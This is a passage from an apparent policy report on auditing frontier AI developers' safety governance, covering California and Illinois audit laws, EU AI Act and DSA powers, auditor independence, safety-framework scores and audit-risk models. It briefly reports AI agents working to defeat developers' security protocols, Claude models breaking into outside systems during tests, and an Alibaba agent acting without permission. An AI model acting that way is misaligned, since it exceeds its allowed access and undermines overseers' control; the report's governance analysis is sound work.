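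Dropping the shield removed that danger along with much of the reason to hire an IVO. A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but an audit can also be used as evidence against the developer. A report that identified a broken release gate months before an accident would be very helpful to the plaintiff, so a cautious company lawyer might prefer not to commission it.

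Secondary accounts disagree about the start dates, partly because the governor changed the timetable within days of signing. The statutes gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs and until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. Executive Order N-9-26, of 18 September, brought these dates forward to 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq's summary gives 1 May for the registry in one place and 1 December in another, and the later date appears to be correct. The statutory ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

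### Putting verifiers inside developers

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for recommendations by 16 November, made with the help of outside experts. One proposal to consider was requiring frontier developers to embed an IVO "onsite in their labs" for regular audits (TheWrap, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*). Another was independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file. As background, the order cites several apparent attempts to use AI products to make bioweapons, and AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols.

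Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to order an emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The report's expert advisers include Gillian Hadfield, who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US government's AI safety institute.

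If the legislature adopted these proposals, California would make audits compulsory and set the criteria itself, neither of which it does now. The second change matters more for the quality of an audit, because a developer could no longer be audited against an easy framework it wrote for itself.

The published outline is less definite about embedding IVOs with developers. Random Lengths News describes verification at all stages but does not mention placing IVOs on developers' premises. Verification during training would be hard to do from documents alone, since developers are unwilling to let training data leave their systems, so the proposal seems to imply some kind of internal access. That could mean an account on the company's machines for a few weeks, which is much less than a permanent place in its offices. All of this needs new legislation, including a change to the clause in SB 813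 that frees developers from any duty to engage an IVO.

### The European Commission chooses its own method

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers to investigate developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, when it sees a need. The Act does not require these developers to commission a yearly audit. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it made information requests that month.

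The Commission would normally begin with such a request. Under Article 91 it can require a developer to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges the developer to keep, and any further information needed to assess compliance. In effect this is a documentation review that the developer cannot refuse. The usual weakness remains, because the developer assembles the answers, but it risks a fine if they are incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

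Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

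The Commission, unlike an auditor under contract, can increase the intensity of an examination after it has begun and without the developer's agreement. It can also decide not to examine a developer at all, so a company that never attracts suspicion might go years without an examination. Illinois, by contrast, will examine every large developer every year, regardless of suspicion. The yearly audit is better for finding an unknown failure in a release gate, while the Commission's powers are better for investigating a suspected one.

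The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which can be read in different ways. A developer might consider a week of queries appropriate for a minor update, while the evaluator might want a month and access to the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to give the word a definite meaning, but they are not binding. The developer first decides what access is appropriate, and the Commission can object later.

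The code also deals mainly with outside evaluation of models. At least once a year, signatories assess for themselves whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. An external audit of governance would be good evidence for that assessment, but the code does not require one.

### Whether inspectors can enter

The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not allow the Commission to enter a developer's premises. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can request documents, information and technical access to the model. If the Commission suspected that a developer had launched a model before the committee met, it could order the company to produce the deployment log and the minutes, but it could not arrive unannounced and copy them.

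The EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product safety checks, lists those powers, which include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. Inspectors investigating the chatbot might therefore be able to enter the developer's premises. But they would be there to check the chatbot's compliance, and it is doubtful how far they could use the visit to examine the developer's decisions about the model.

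The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is much more explicit about the form of an audit. Companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year if their platform or search engine has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has designated it as very large. Under Article 37, they must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their oral or written questions. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. Companies publish the audit reports but can remove confidential information.

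The Commission also has its own inspection powers. Article 69 of the DSA allows its officials to enter a company's premises, examine and copy records, seal rooms, and require explanations of how the organisation and its algorithms work. They can bring outside auditors or experts. A company that breaks the DSA's main obligations risks a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and one that refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 1%.

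An AI developer comes under these rules only if one of its services qualifies as a very large platform or search engine, and then only for its duties in running that service. The DSA audit does not cover how the developer trains models or runs agents internally. Still, European legislators were willing to subject large technology companies to both a compulsory yearly audit and a right of entry when they passed the DSA. Two years later, they passed the AI Act with neither requirement for general-purpose models.

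An order for logs and source code, backed by a 3% fine, will produce most of the evidence about a release. The right of entry helps when a company might alter or destroy records before it answers, but it helps less if the offices and servers are in another country, where the Commission's officials cannot simply enter.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must undergo an audit or inquiry | Who carries it out | Criteria | Access | Frequency | Consequence |
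|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Nobody | An evaluator the developer accepts | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed | Bad publicity, if the contract allows publication |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by voluntary commitment | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | Whether controls work as intended | Not set | Not set | Report to a board committee; no penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | An independent third party the developer retains | The Act, including the developer's framework | Rules set by the Act | Yearly | Publication rules; reported penalties of up to $3 million per violation |
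| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | A registered auditor from 2029, who may also be an IVO | State law that applies to the developer's controls | As agreed; the auditor must report gaps | As agreed | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any provider the Commission investigates | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Act | Documents, the model, source code; no right of entry | When the Commission sees a need | Orders to fix or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of turnover |
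| DSA audit | Very large platforms and search engines | An independent auditor the company pays | The DSA's duties and related codes of conduct | All relevant data and premises | At least yearly | Public report; the company must answer recommendations |
| DSA inspection | Very large platforms and search engines | The Commission | The DSA | Entry, copies of records, explanations | When the Commission sees a need | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |

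As of November 2026, none of the American rules in the table yet required a developer to have its safety governance audited. The placements of METR and Apollo are based on contracts, and will be for some time.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The audited company chooses its auditor in every arrangement in the table except the Commission's own inquiries, and it usually pays for the audit. This gives it influence when it selects the firm, when the two agree on the scope, and when the contract comes up for renewal. A company that only needs to show that it had an audit has reason to choose a light one, which costs less and is less likely to find something embarrassing.

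Legislators have dealt mainly with the crudest abuses. SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. The DSA also bans contingent fees. These bans stop a company from paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year.

AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from assessing a control that it designed, built or operated for the developer. Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI debug its training, could not conduct a covered audit of that work. The bill also bars an auditor from conducting an audit if it has a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The audit fee alone does not count as such an interest, but the wording leaves open whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify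 Accenture.

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for twelve months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as they finish. In a small field where developers pay very well, the prospect of such a job seriously tempts auditors to be agreeable. The law is stricter about people who move from the company to the auditor. Those who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait twelve months after leaving the company before they can audit it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

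The DSA is stricter in some respects. An auditing firm must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, must promise not to sell any for twelve months afterwards, and cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

None of these rules sets the scope of the audit, which affects its intensity at least as much as the auditor's integrity does. Desai describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, does its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. An auditor could meet all of California's independence requirements and still do this, truthfully answering a question that the company chose because the answer would be good. Independence rules protect the auditor's findings from influence, but only minimum requirements for scope and access can prevent the company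 from limiting the audit to favourable questions.

Good evidence from pollution auditing shows that it matters who selects and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of the readings taken again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to reduce their pollution.

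The experimenters made these changes together, so the effect of the payment alone is unknown. Measuring the smoke from a chimney a second time is also much easier than checking an auditor's opinion of a safety committee. But the result is in the expected direction, and there is no obvious reason AI auditors would be immune to the same pressures.

A legal duty to have an audit could make the problem worse. When audits are voluntary, developers often buy them to persuade sceptics, and a thorough audit is more persuasive. Once Illinois makes every large developer buy an audit, some will want the cheapest one that satisfies the attorney general, and careful auditors will lose those contracts on price. The rules on access and publication in SB 315 may prevent this, depending on how the state enforces them. If the rules turn out to be loose, Illinois could end up with more audits that are less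 intensive on average.

One remedy is to have the developer pay for the audit but not choose the auditor. A regulator would collect the fee, assign an auditor from an approved list and set the minimum scope. California's designated IVOs will soon form such a list. But few organisations know how to do this work, and some of the best already have ties to the developers. A regulator that picked at random from a short list might send a general accounting firm to examine the monitoring of AI agents. It could avoid that by selecting an auditor to suit each audit, but it would then need enough expertise to choose well.

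## How outsiders judge the maturity of internal governance

A developer's internal safety governance is mature if the company has a policy, staff follow it, someone independent inside the company checks that they do, managers correct failures, and the board hears about those failures. An outside auditor can look for evidence of all five. The public usually sees only the policy, so most public scores of AI developers mainly measure that.

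### Evidence of maturity

The table applies the five elements to a release gate.

| Element | Evidence that shows it | Weaker evidence that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | A dated rule on who approves a launch, what they must read and what blocks it | A statement of principles |
| Staff follow it | An approval before every launch, and cases where the gate stopped one | A slide that describes the process |
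| Someone independent checks it | Reports by people who do not build or launch models, or answer to those who do | A review by the team that runs the gate |
| Managers correct failures | A named owner, a deadline and a later test of the fix | A ticket marked "closed" |
| The board hears of failures | Minutes in which directors receive bad news and act on it | A yearly presentation on safety |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes several tests that external auditors can use. They can look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a launch. If a committee has approved every model for three years, the models may all have been safe, or its members may not dare to refuse. An auditor who finds no refusals should ask the members which launch they came closest to refusing. Auditors can also search unredacted minutes for launches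 that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. Finally, they can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the model that the testers examined with that of the model in public use, and the developer should explain any difference.

A developer may run its release gate well and its incident response badly, so auditors should judge each process separately. They should also report on each of the five elements, because an average score could hide the fact that nobody checks whether a good policy is followed.

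### Size, spending, intentions and low risk

A large company's governance is not necessarily mature. Equifax, the US credit bureau, had risk registers and written incident procedures in 2017, when attackers got in through vulnerabilities it knew about and had not patched. Spending is also a poor guide, because a developer can employ hundreds of safety researchers and still let one executive waive a test.

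Good intentions are some evidence of mature governance, because people who care about safety often build better controls. But leaders' public statements are weak evidence of good intentions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

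Low risk also doesn't show that a developer's governance is mature. METR judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 to be very low partly because the model was not very capable. A developer whose models can do little harm may be safe with hardly any governance, but that may change when it trains a more capable model.

### Internal audit functions

Listed companies and banks usually have an internal audit function, a department that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board. The internal audit proposal adapts this function to AI developers. It is also relevant to European rules, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how the company manages systemic risk.

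A chief audit executive would lead the internal audit function and report directly to the board. Her staff would work separately from the product and safety teams, and their pay would not depend on whether a model launches. She would list everything in the company that could be audited, rank the items by the risk that remains after existing controls, and propose an annual plan for the board to approve. One illustrative plan sets aside 100 days to audit the tests of dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 for the filters that block harmful output and 80 for incident response. For AI developers, the proposal recommends revising the plan at set points during the year, such as every quarter.

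The auditors would work at three layers:

- At the model layer, they check whether capability tests reflect what the model can really do and whether its filters hold up under attack. This is the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest.
- At the system layer, they check access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response in live operation. They can learn whether staff would notice a successful attack on the filters, but not how often such attacks succeed.
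- At the governance layer, they check who makes decisions, what information those people have and whether anyone can overrule them. This work is cheap and its findings last longest. But governance can look sound while technical controls are failing, as at Equifax.

A release gate needs all three. The committee may follow its procedure perfectly and still approve a dangerous model because the tests were poor.

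A developer can staff its internal audit function itself, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The proposal favours an internal chief audit executive who can call in outside specialists, because the most sensitive material can then stay inside the company. It also warns that auditors recruited from technical teams may check controls they recently helped to design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. This advice is sensible, but it is based on practice in other industries, and there are no results from an AI developer that has tried the whole arrangement.

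### When an outside auditor can rely on internal auditors

Internal auditors work at the company all year, know where it keeps its records and may see material the company would not show to outsiders. If they have already checked a year's launches against approvals, an outside auditor can repeat only part of that work and spend the time saved on questions the internal auditors did not ask. The extra time could help considerably when the outside team is as small as METR's six people at Anthropic.

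But careless or timid internal auditors would pass their errors on. Before relying on their work, an outside auditor should test several things:

- Who can dismiss the chief audit executive and who sets her pay? If the chief executive does both, a harsh report could cost her the job.
- Has anyone on her staff audited a control that they designed or ran?
- Did the internal auditors get all the evidence they requested? If they did not, their reports should admit it and claim only limited assurance.
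- Do their findings hold up when someone repeats the work? The outside auditor could recheck a few of the launches they passed, then search the deployment log for launches they never looked at. An unexplained discrepancy is a reason to redo the rest.
- Did managers fix what the internal auditors found? Suppose the finding was that the company deleted records of suspicious sessions before anyone could investigate them, and managers agreed to keep such records for 90 days. The outside auditor can pick a session flagged 80 days ago and see whether its record still exists.

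Even good internal auditors are badly placed to judge the board, because they report to it. The outside auditor should examine for herself how the directors respond to bad news.

### Scores of published safety frameworks

The most detailed public scores come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

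A framework scores 0% on a criterion that it does not mention, 50% if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A phrase like "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher drafted the scores for three of the groups of criteria, another drafted those for governance, and two more reviewed them all. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

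Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly expected because the criteria are deliberately aspirational, but a company that matched the best provision in the industry on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and the score of such a company is widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance methods already exist in other industries but most AI developers have not adopted them, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

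| Company | Overall | Governance | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% | 25% |

Seven of the twelve companies (the three in the table, plus Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver) scored 0% for internal audit because their frameworks give internal auditors no part in managing AI risk. They may still have internal auditors, as Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are listed companies, where internal audit is standard. Microsoft scored 50% for noting that its framework falls under its ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit, though it is unclear whether those auditors examine AI risks.

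Companies did better on external audit, but several of their commitments are narrow. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to yearly external audits of compliance with its framework, which Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write. Anthropic committed to roughly yearly reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a model but not judge whether the approval was justified. OpenAI required outside checks of its security and safeguards but did not commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework, the question at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

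All twelve companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without suppression. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers comply with their own frameworks, and that no standardised external audits exist.

### Later grades and changed commitments

Frameworks change, so a score can go out of date quickly. Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had finished their assessment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

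Other companies had loosened their wording earlier. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", so an auditor could no longer tell from the document whom to interview.

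Weakening a policy makes it easier to comply with, but does not by itself prove that governance is immature, because a careful company may drop a commitment that turned out to be unworkable. An auditor would want to know who proposed the change, on what evidence, whether the board approved it, and whether it came just before a launch that the old version would have blocked. Anthropic published extensive reasons for its change, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

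The Future of Life Institute published more recent grades in July 2026, covering evidence up to 3 June. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The panel used SaferAI's indicators but gave its own grades, with no fixed weights, so Anthropic's B- does not show an improvement on its 34% from SaferAI. SaferAI also updated its ratings that month, so the percentages above are no longer its latest. The panel's complaints about audits were much the same as before. It found no internal or external audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's framework, and the institute recommended that Meta establish one.

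These grades have other weaknesses as a measure of maturity. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute has to assume that official reports are true. The grade for information sharing also depends partly on whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could decline to endorse that policy and still run its release gate well.

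On whistleblowing, though, the panel did compare policy with conduct. It considered Meta's written policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already noted a persistent gap between companies' published governance frameworks and their actual practice.

### Two developers that the scores would misjudge

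Suppose a developer copies the best provision in the industry on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, well above any of the twelve companies. Suppose also that its engineers call urgent launches "experiments" to avoid needing approval, its risk officer signs whatever reaches her, and its internal auditors read the policy but never open the deployment log. None of this would lower its score. In a milder, real case, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results.

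Suppose another developer has a two-page policy that says little more than that the head of testing approves every launch. The policy would score close to zero on most criteria. Yet the head of testing reads all the results and has refused two launches this year. A colleague from another department reviews her decisions every month, and the board hears of each refusal. Real companies also do things that their frameworks do not mention. Anthropic was among the twelve that scored 0% on letting outsiders publish without interference, but in October 2026 it gave METR a contract without a veto.

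An auditor could tell the two developers apart in a few days by comparing the deployment log with the approvals and talking to the people who gave them. The developer with the short policy is probably safer this year. Its good practice may end when the head of testing leaves, but it could write down what it already does within a few weeks. The developer with the excellent framework has a problem that is harder to fix, because its staff have learned that they don't have to follow the rules.

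Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make both mistakes, and that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They respond that companies ought to document these practices publicly. This is a good response if the purpose is accountability, because the public cannot hold a company to a rule it has never seen, but it does not make the score a measure of maturity. An auditor can use a framework score to decide which commitments to test, but a high score is not a reason to expect the company to pass.

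Some companies can also make ambitious commitments more easily than others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. These companies may have better ideas, or, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, they may be under less pressure to carry out what they publish.

### What incidents reveal

A developer that reports many incidents may be careless or good at finding them. Suppose one developer has 24 control failures in a year and finds and reports 18, while another has 40 and finds and reports 4. Anyone who counts only reported incidents will prefer the second. An auditor could correct for this by planting harmless test failures, such as dummy launches without an approval. If staff at the first developer catch 15 of 20 and staff at the second catch 2 of 20, dividing each company's reported incidents by its catch rate gives the true totals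 of 24 and 40. This estimate assumes that real failures are as easy to notice as planted ones.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, are evidence of both weak and strong governance. The models should not have been able to reach those systems, so a control had failed. But the company also searched its records for such cases and published what it found, which required both the ability to detect them and the willingness to disclose them.

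That search missed a fourth incident. A good internal audit function would have checked whether the search was complete before the company relied on it. Anthropic later disclosed the missed incident and searched far more widely, which is a serious correction. The case suggests that Anthropic reports and corrects failures well but was too slow to check its own work. An auditor would still need to know when the board first heard of the incidents and whether anyone has since tested the controls that failed.

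How a company responds to incidents deserves more weight than how many it has. For example, after an AI agent at Alibaba Cloud acted without permission, the Future of Life Institute's panel credited the company with having "properly addressed" the incident. Letting the same fault happen again after declaring it fixed is hard to excuse.

Companies with no reported incidents are hard to judge. The panel's reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, none of which had any reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation. Some noted the clean record, while others found little to evaluate. If the incident log is empty, an auditor with access to the company should test whether staff would notice a failure and feel safe reporting it.

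## Whether audit intensity should follow maturity

Some developers check their own release gates, fix what fails and tell their boards about it, while others have little more than a policy. It looks wasteful to audit both with the same intensity. The case for giving mature developers lighter audits runs as follows:

1. Audit capacity is scarce, so auditors have to choose where to spend it.
2. Mature controls make failures less likely.
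3. Outsiders can observe how mature a developer's governance is.
4. Mature developers therefore need lighter audits, which frees auditors to spend more time elsewhere.

The three premises are partly true, but the argument leaves out how much harm a failure would cause, which can matter more than maturity.

### The shortage of auditors

Auditors of AI developers are scarce. In 2025 Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could review whether a developer follows its safety framework, and none had every skill the work requires. Evaluation firms such as METR had limited capacity and had never reviewed compliance, while the Big Four accounting firms knew little about frontier AI. METR has since taken on an assessment of Anthropic's safety practices with a team of six. Brundage and colleagues note that many of the experts own shares in the companies they would audit. They also worry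 that auditors will refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they would earn.

Money is a smaller obstacle. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in Illinois, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of that revenue. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so higher pay and more training could relieve the shortage within a few years. (Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting graduate students and other academic researchers.)

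For now, auditors have to choose which developers to audit most intensively, but limited audit capacity alone is no reason to choose by maturity. Brundage and colleagues base the level of audit on capability instead. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art, such as any that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best one at the time. Under that rule, a developer that builds a powerful enough model moves up a level, regardless of how good its governance is.

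### Whether mature controls prevent failures

Mature controls should prevent ordinary mistakes. Staff are less likely to launch the wrong version of a model if two people have to confirm that it is the one that was tested, and an internal auditor checks every quarter that they do. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have compared failure rates at AI developers with mature and immature governance. The comparison would be hard with so few developers.

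Controls help less when their designers did not foresee the danger, or when the person who wants to break a rule is in charge of the people who enforce it.

Even if failures are rarer at mature developers, they may be worse. Suppose a mature developer has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year and an immature one has a 10% chance. If a failure at the mature developer would do 50 times as much damage because its models are more capable, its expected harm is ten times as high. Something like this combination is realistic, since Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores in SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks and also build some of the most capable models.

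### How well outsiders can observe maturity

Published frameworks don't reliably show what staff do, so an auditor has to grade maturity from inside the company. Homewood and colleagues describe a method in which the company or a hired firm lists the processes that the safety framework requires, describes each one at five levels of maturity and sets a target level. The reviewer then compares the company's practice with the target. The paper's example is a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities.

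| Level | What a reviewer would find |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | Little or no forecasting |
| 2. Repeatable | A written process, and forecasts on a regular cycle |
| 3. Defined and managed | Consistent forecasts that managers use fully in their decisions |
| 4. Sustained | Outside feedback, and records of how accurate past forecasts were |
| 5. Optimized | Accuracy on a par with the best forecasters, which the reviewer can recalculate |

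The target is often the third level, since not every process has to be excellent. The level descriptions are specific enough that two reviewers might well agree on a grade. But each process needs its own scale, which Homewood and colleagues expect to be expensive to write, and companies in other industries seldom use such scales to assess compliance. Employees may keep quiet about what they know because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, or stand to gain financially from a launch.

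Grades also go out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly grade would have to cover about three releases. Governance changes more slowly than models do, but a grade from a calm year may not predict how a committee will behave when a rival is about to launch a model.

Maturity can also shorten an audit without making it less thorough. If a developer keeps complete, dated records of every approval, an auditor can check a year's launches in a few days. At a disorganised developer, she may need weeks just to find out which models it launched. This saving is easy to justify because it comes from better evidence and doesn't require her to trust the company more. Skipping half the launches because the company seems reliable also saves time, but it does require more trust and depends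 on the maturity grade being right.

### Help before an audit

A rival view is that an immature developer first needs help building controls, because there is little to audit yet. If a company has no release gate, an auditor can establish that in an afternoon. Another six weeks of auditing would not change the finding, and the company could spend the money on designing a gate instead. More audit time will not help with vague commitments either, until the company makes them specific.

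Audit intensity should follow maturity when the audit covers controls, but a company without controls still launches models. When a client's controls are weak, financial auditors stop relying on them and test more of the client's transactions directly. An AI auditor could likewise examine each launch to learn what the company tested, which safeguards were running and what went wrong afterwards. An immature developer may therefore need a smaller audit of its controls but a larger audit of its conduct.

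The auditor should not provide the help herself, because she would later have to judge her own advice. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets a rule of this kind for certifiers of AI management systems. Its clauses appear in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body. Certifiers may not advise their clients on AI management or risk management, or carry out internal audits for them. They may point out opportunities for improvement during an audit but may not recommend specific solutions.

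How long a developer can receive help before a full audit depends on what it is building. Six months seems reasonable if its models can do little harm. If it is about to launch a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it should postpone the launch until it has basic controls, because neither help nor an audit is enough.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors have a formula for deciding how much work a client's controls can save them:

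audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a serious error and the auditor approves them anyway. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. In an audit of a release gate, the error could be a launch without the required safeguards.

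The auditor cannot change the first two risks, but she can reduce detection risk by doing a more intensive audit. She therefore sets a target for audit risk and divides it by the first two risks to find how much detection risk she can allow.

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these risks at an AI developer. Both developers have an assumed inherent risk of 0.9.

| Developer | Control risk | Detection risk allowed, 5% target | Detection risk allowed, 1% target |
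|---|---|---|---|
| Immature | 0.9 | About 6% | About 1% |
| Mature | 0.3 | About 19% | About 4% |

With a 5% target, the share of failures the auditor can miss at the mature developer is 0.05 ÷ (0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.19. The auditor can miss almost one failure in five there and still meet the target, but only about one in sixteen at the immature developer. The maturity argument rests on this difference, and it is sound within its limits.

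A 5% chance of wrongly approving a gate may be tolerable if a failure would embarrass the company, but not if it could kill many people. Cutting the target to 1% reduces the mature developer's allowance to about 4%, so its audit has to be more intensive than the immature developer's was at the 5% target. This is because good controls cut the risk to a third in this example, while the target for the graver harm is five times lower.

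By the same formula, overestimating a developer's maturity raises audit risk above the target. If the auditor assumes a control risk of 0.3 and plans an audit with a detection risk of 19%, but the controls are really as weak as the immature developer's, the true audit risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.19, or about 15%. That is three times the target, and nothing in the audit report would reveal it.

Another weakness is that multiplying the risks treats them as independent, when they often have a common cause. A chief executive determined to launch can overrule the committee and also mislead the auditor, in which case the controls and the audit fail together. The product of the separate risks then understates the danger.

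AI auditors could borrow two safeguards from financial auditing. International auditing standards let an auditor rely on a control only after testing that it works. They also require some direct testing of every material part of the accounts, however good the controls seem.

### Whether an audit deters

The audit risk model is mainly about errors. A developer that breaks its own rules deliberately is making a choice, and an audit may change that choice. In the simplest model, a developer skips its release gate if the gain exceeds the penalty it can expect. To deter it, the share of periods in which an audit takes place must satisfy this condition:

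audit frequency ≥ gain ÷ (chance of detection × penalty)

The chance of detection here is the chance that an audit, if it happens, finds the violation. Suppose, again for illustration, that skipping the gate is worth 10 to the developer and the penalty is 100. If an audit has a 50% chance of finding the violation, auditing in 20% of periods is enough to deter the developer. If the chance is only 10%, deterrence requires an audit in every period. Below 10%, even that would not be enough unless the penalty increased.

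Light audits can therefore cost more than thorough ones for the same deterrence. Suppose a $1 million audit has a 50% chance of detection and a $300,000 audit has a 10% chance. The first deters if it happens in one period out of five, at an average cost of $200,000 per period. The second has to happen every period, at $300,000 each time. The prices are close to Brundage and colleagues' estimates for AAL-2 and AAL-1, but the detection rates are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.

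Maturity affects the condition only in so far as good internal auditors make a violation harder to hide. If a rival's launch makes speed much more valuable, mature and immature developers both gain more from skipping the gate. The reported maximum penalty in Illinois, $3 million per violation, will not on its own deter a company that would gain more than that from an early launch, however often auditors come.

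The condition also assumes that the developer cannot predict when the audit will happen. If the developer knows the dates, auditors should also examine logs from the periods between audits.

### Certification rules that reward maturity

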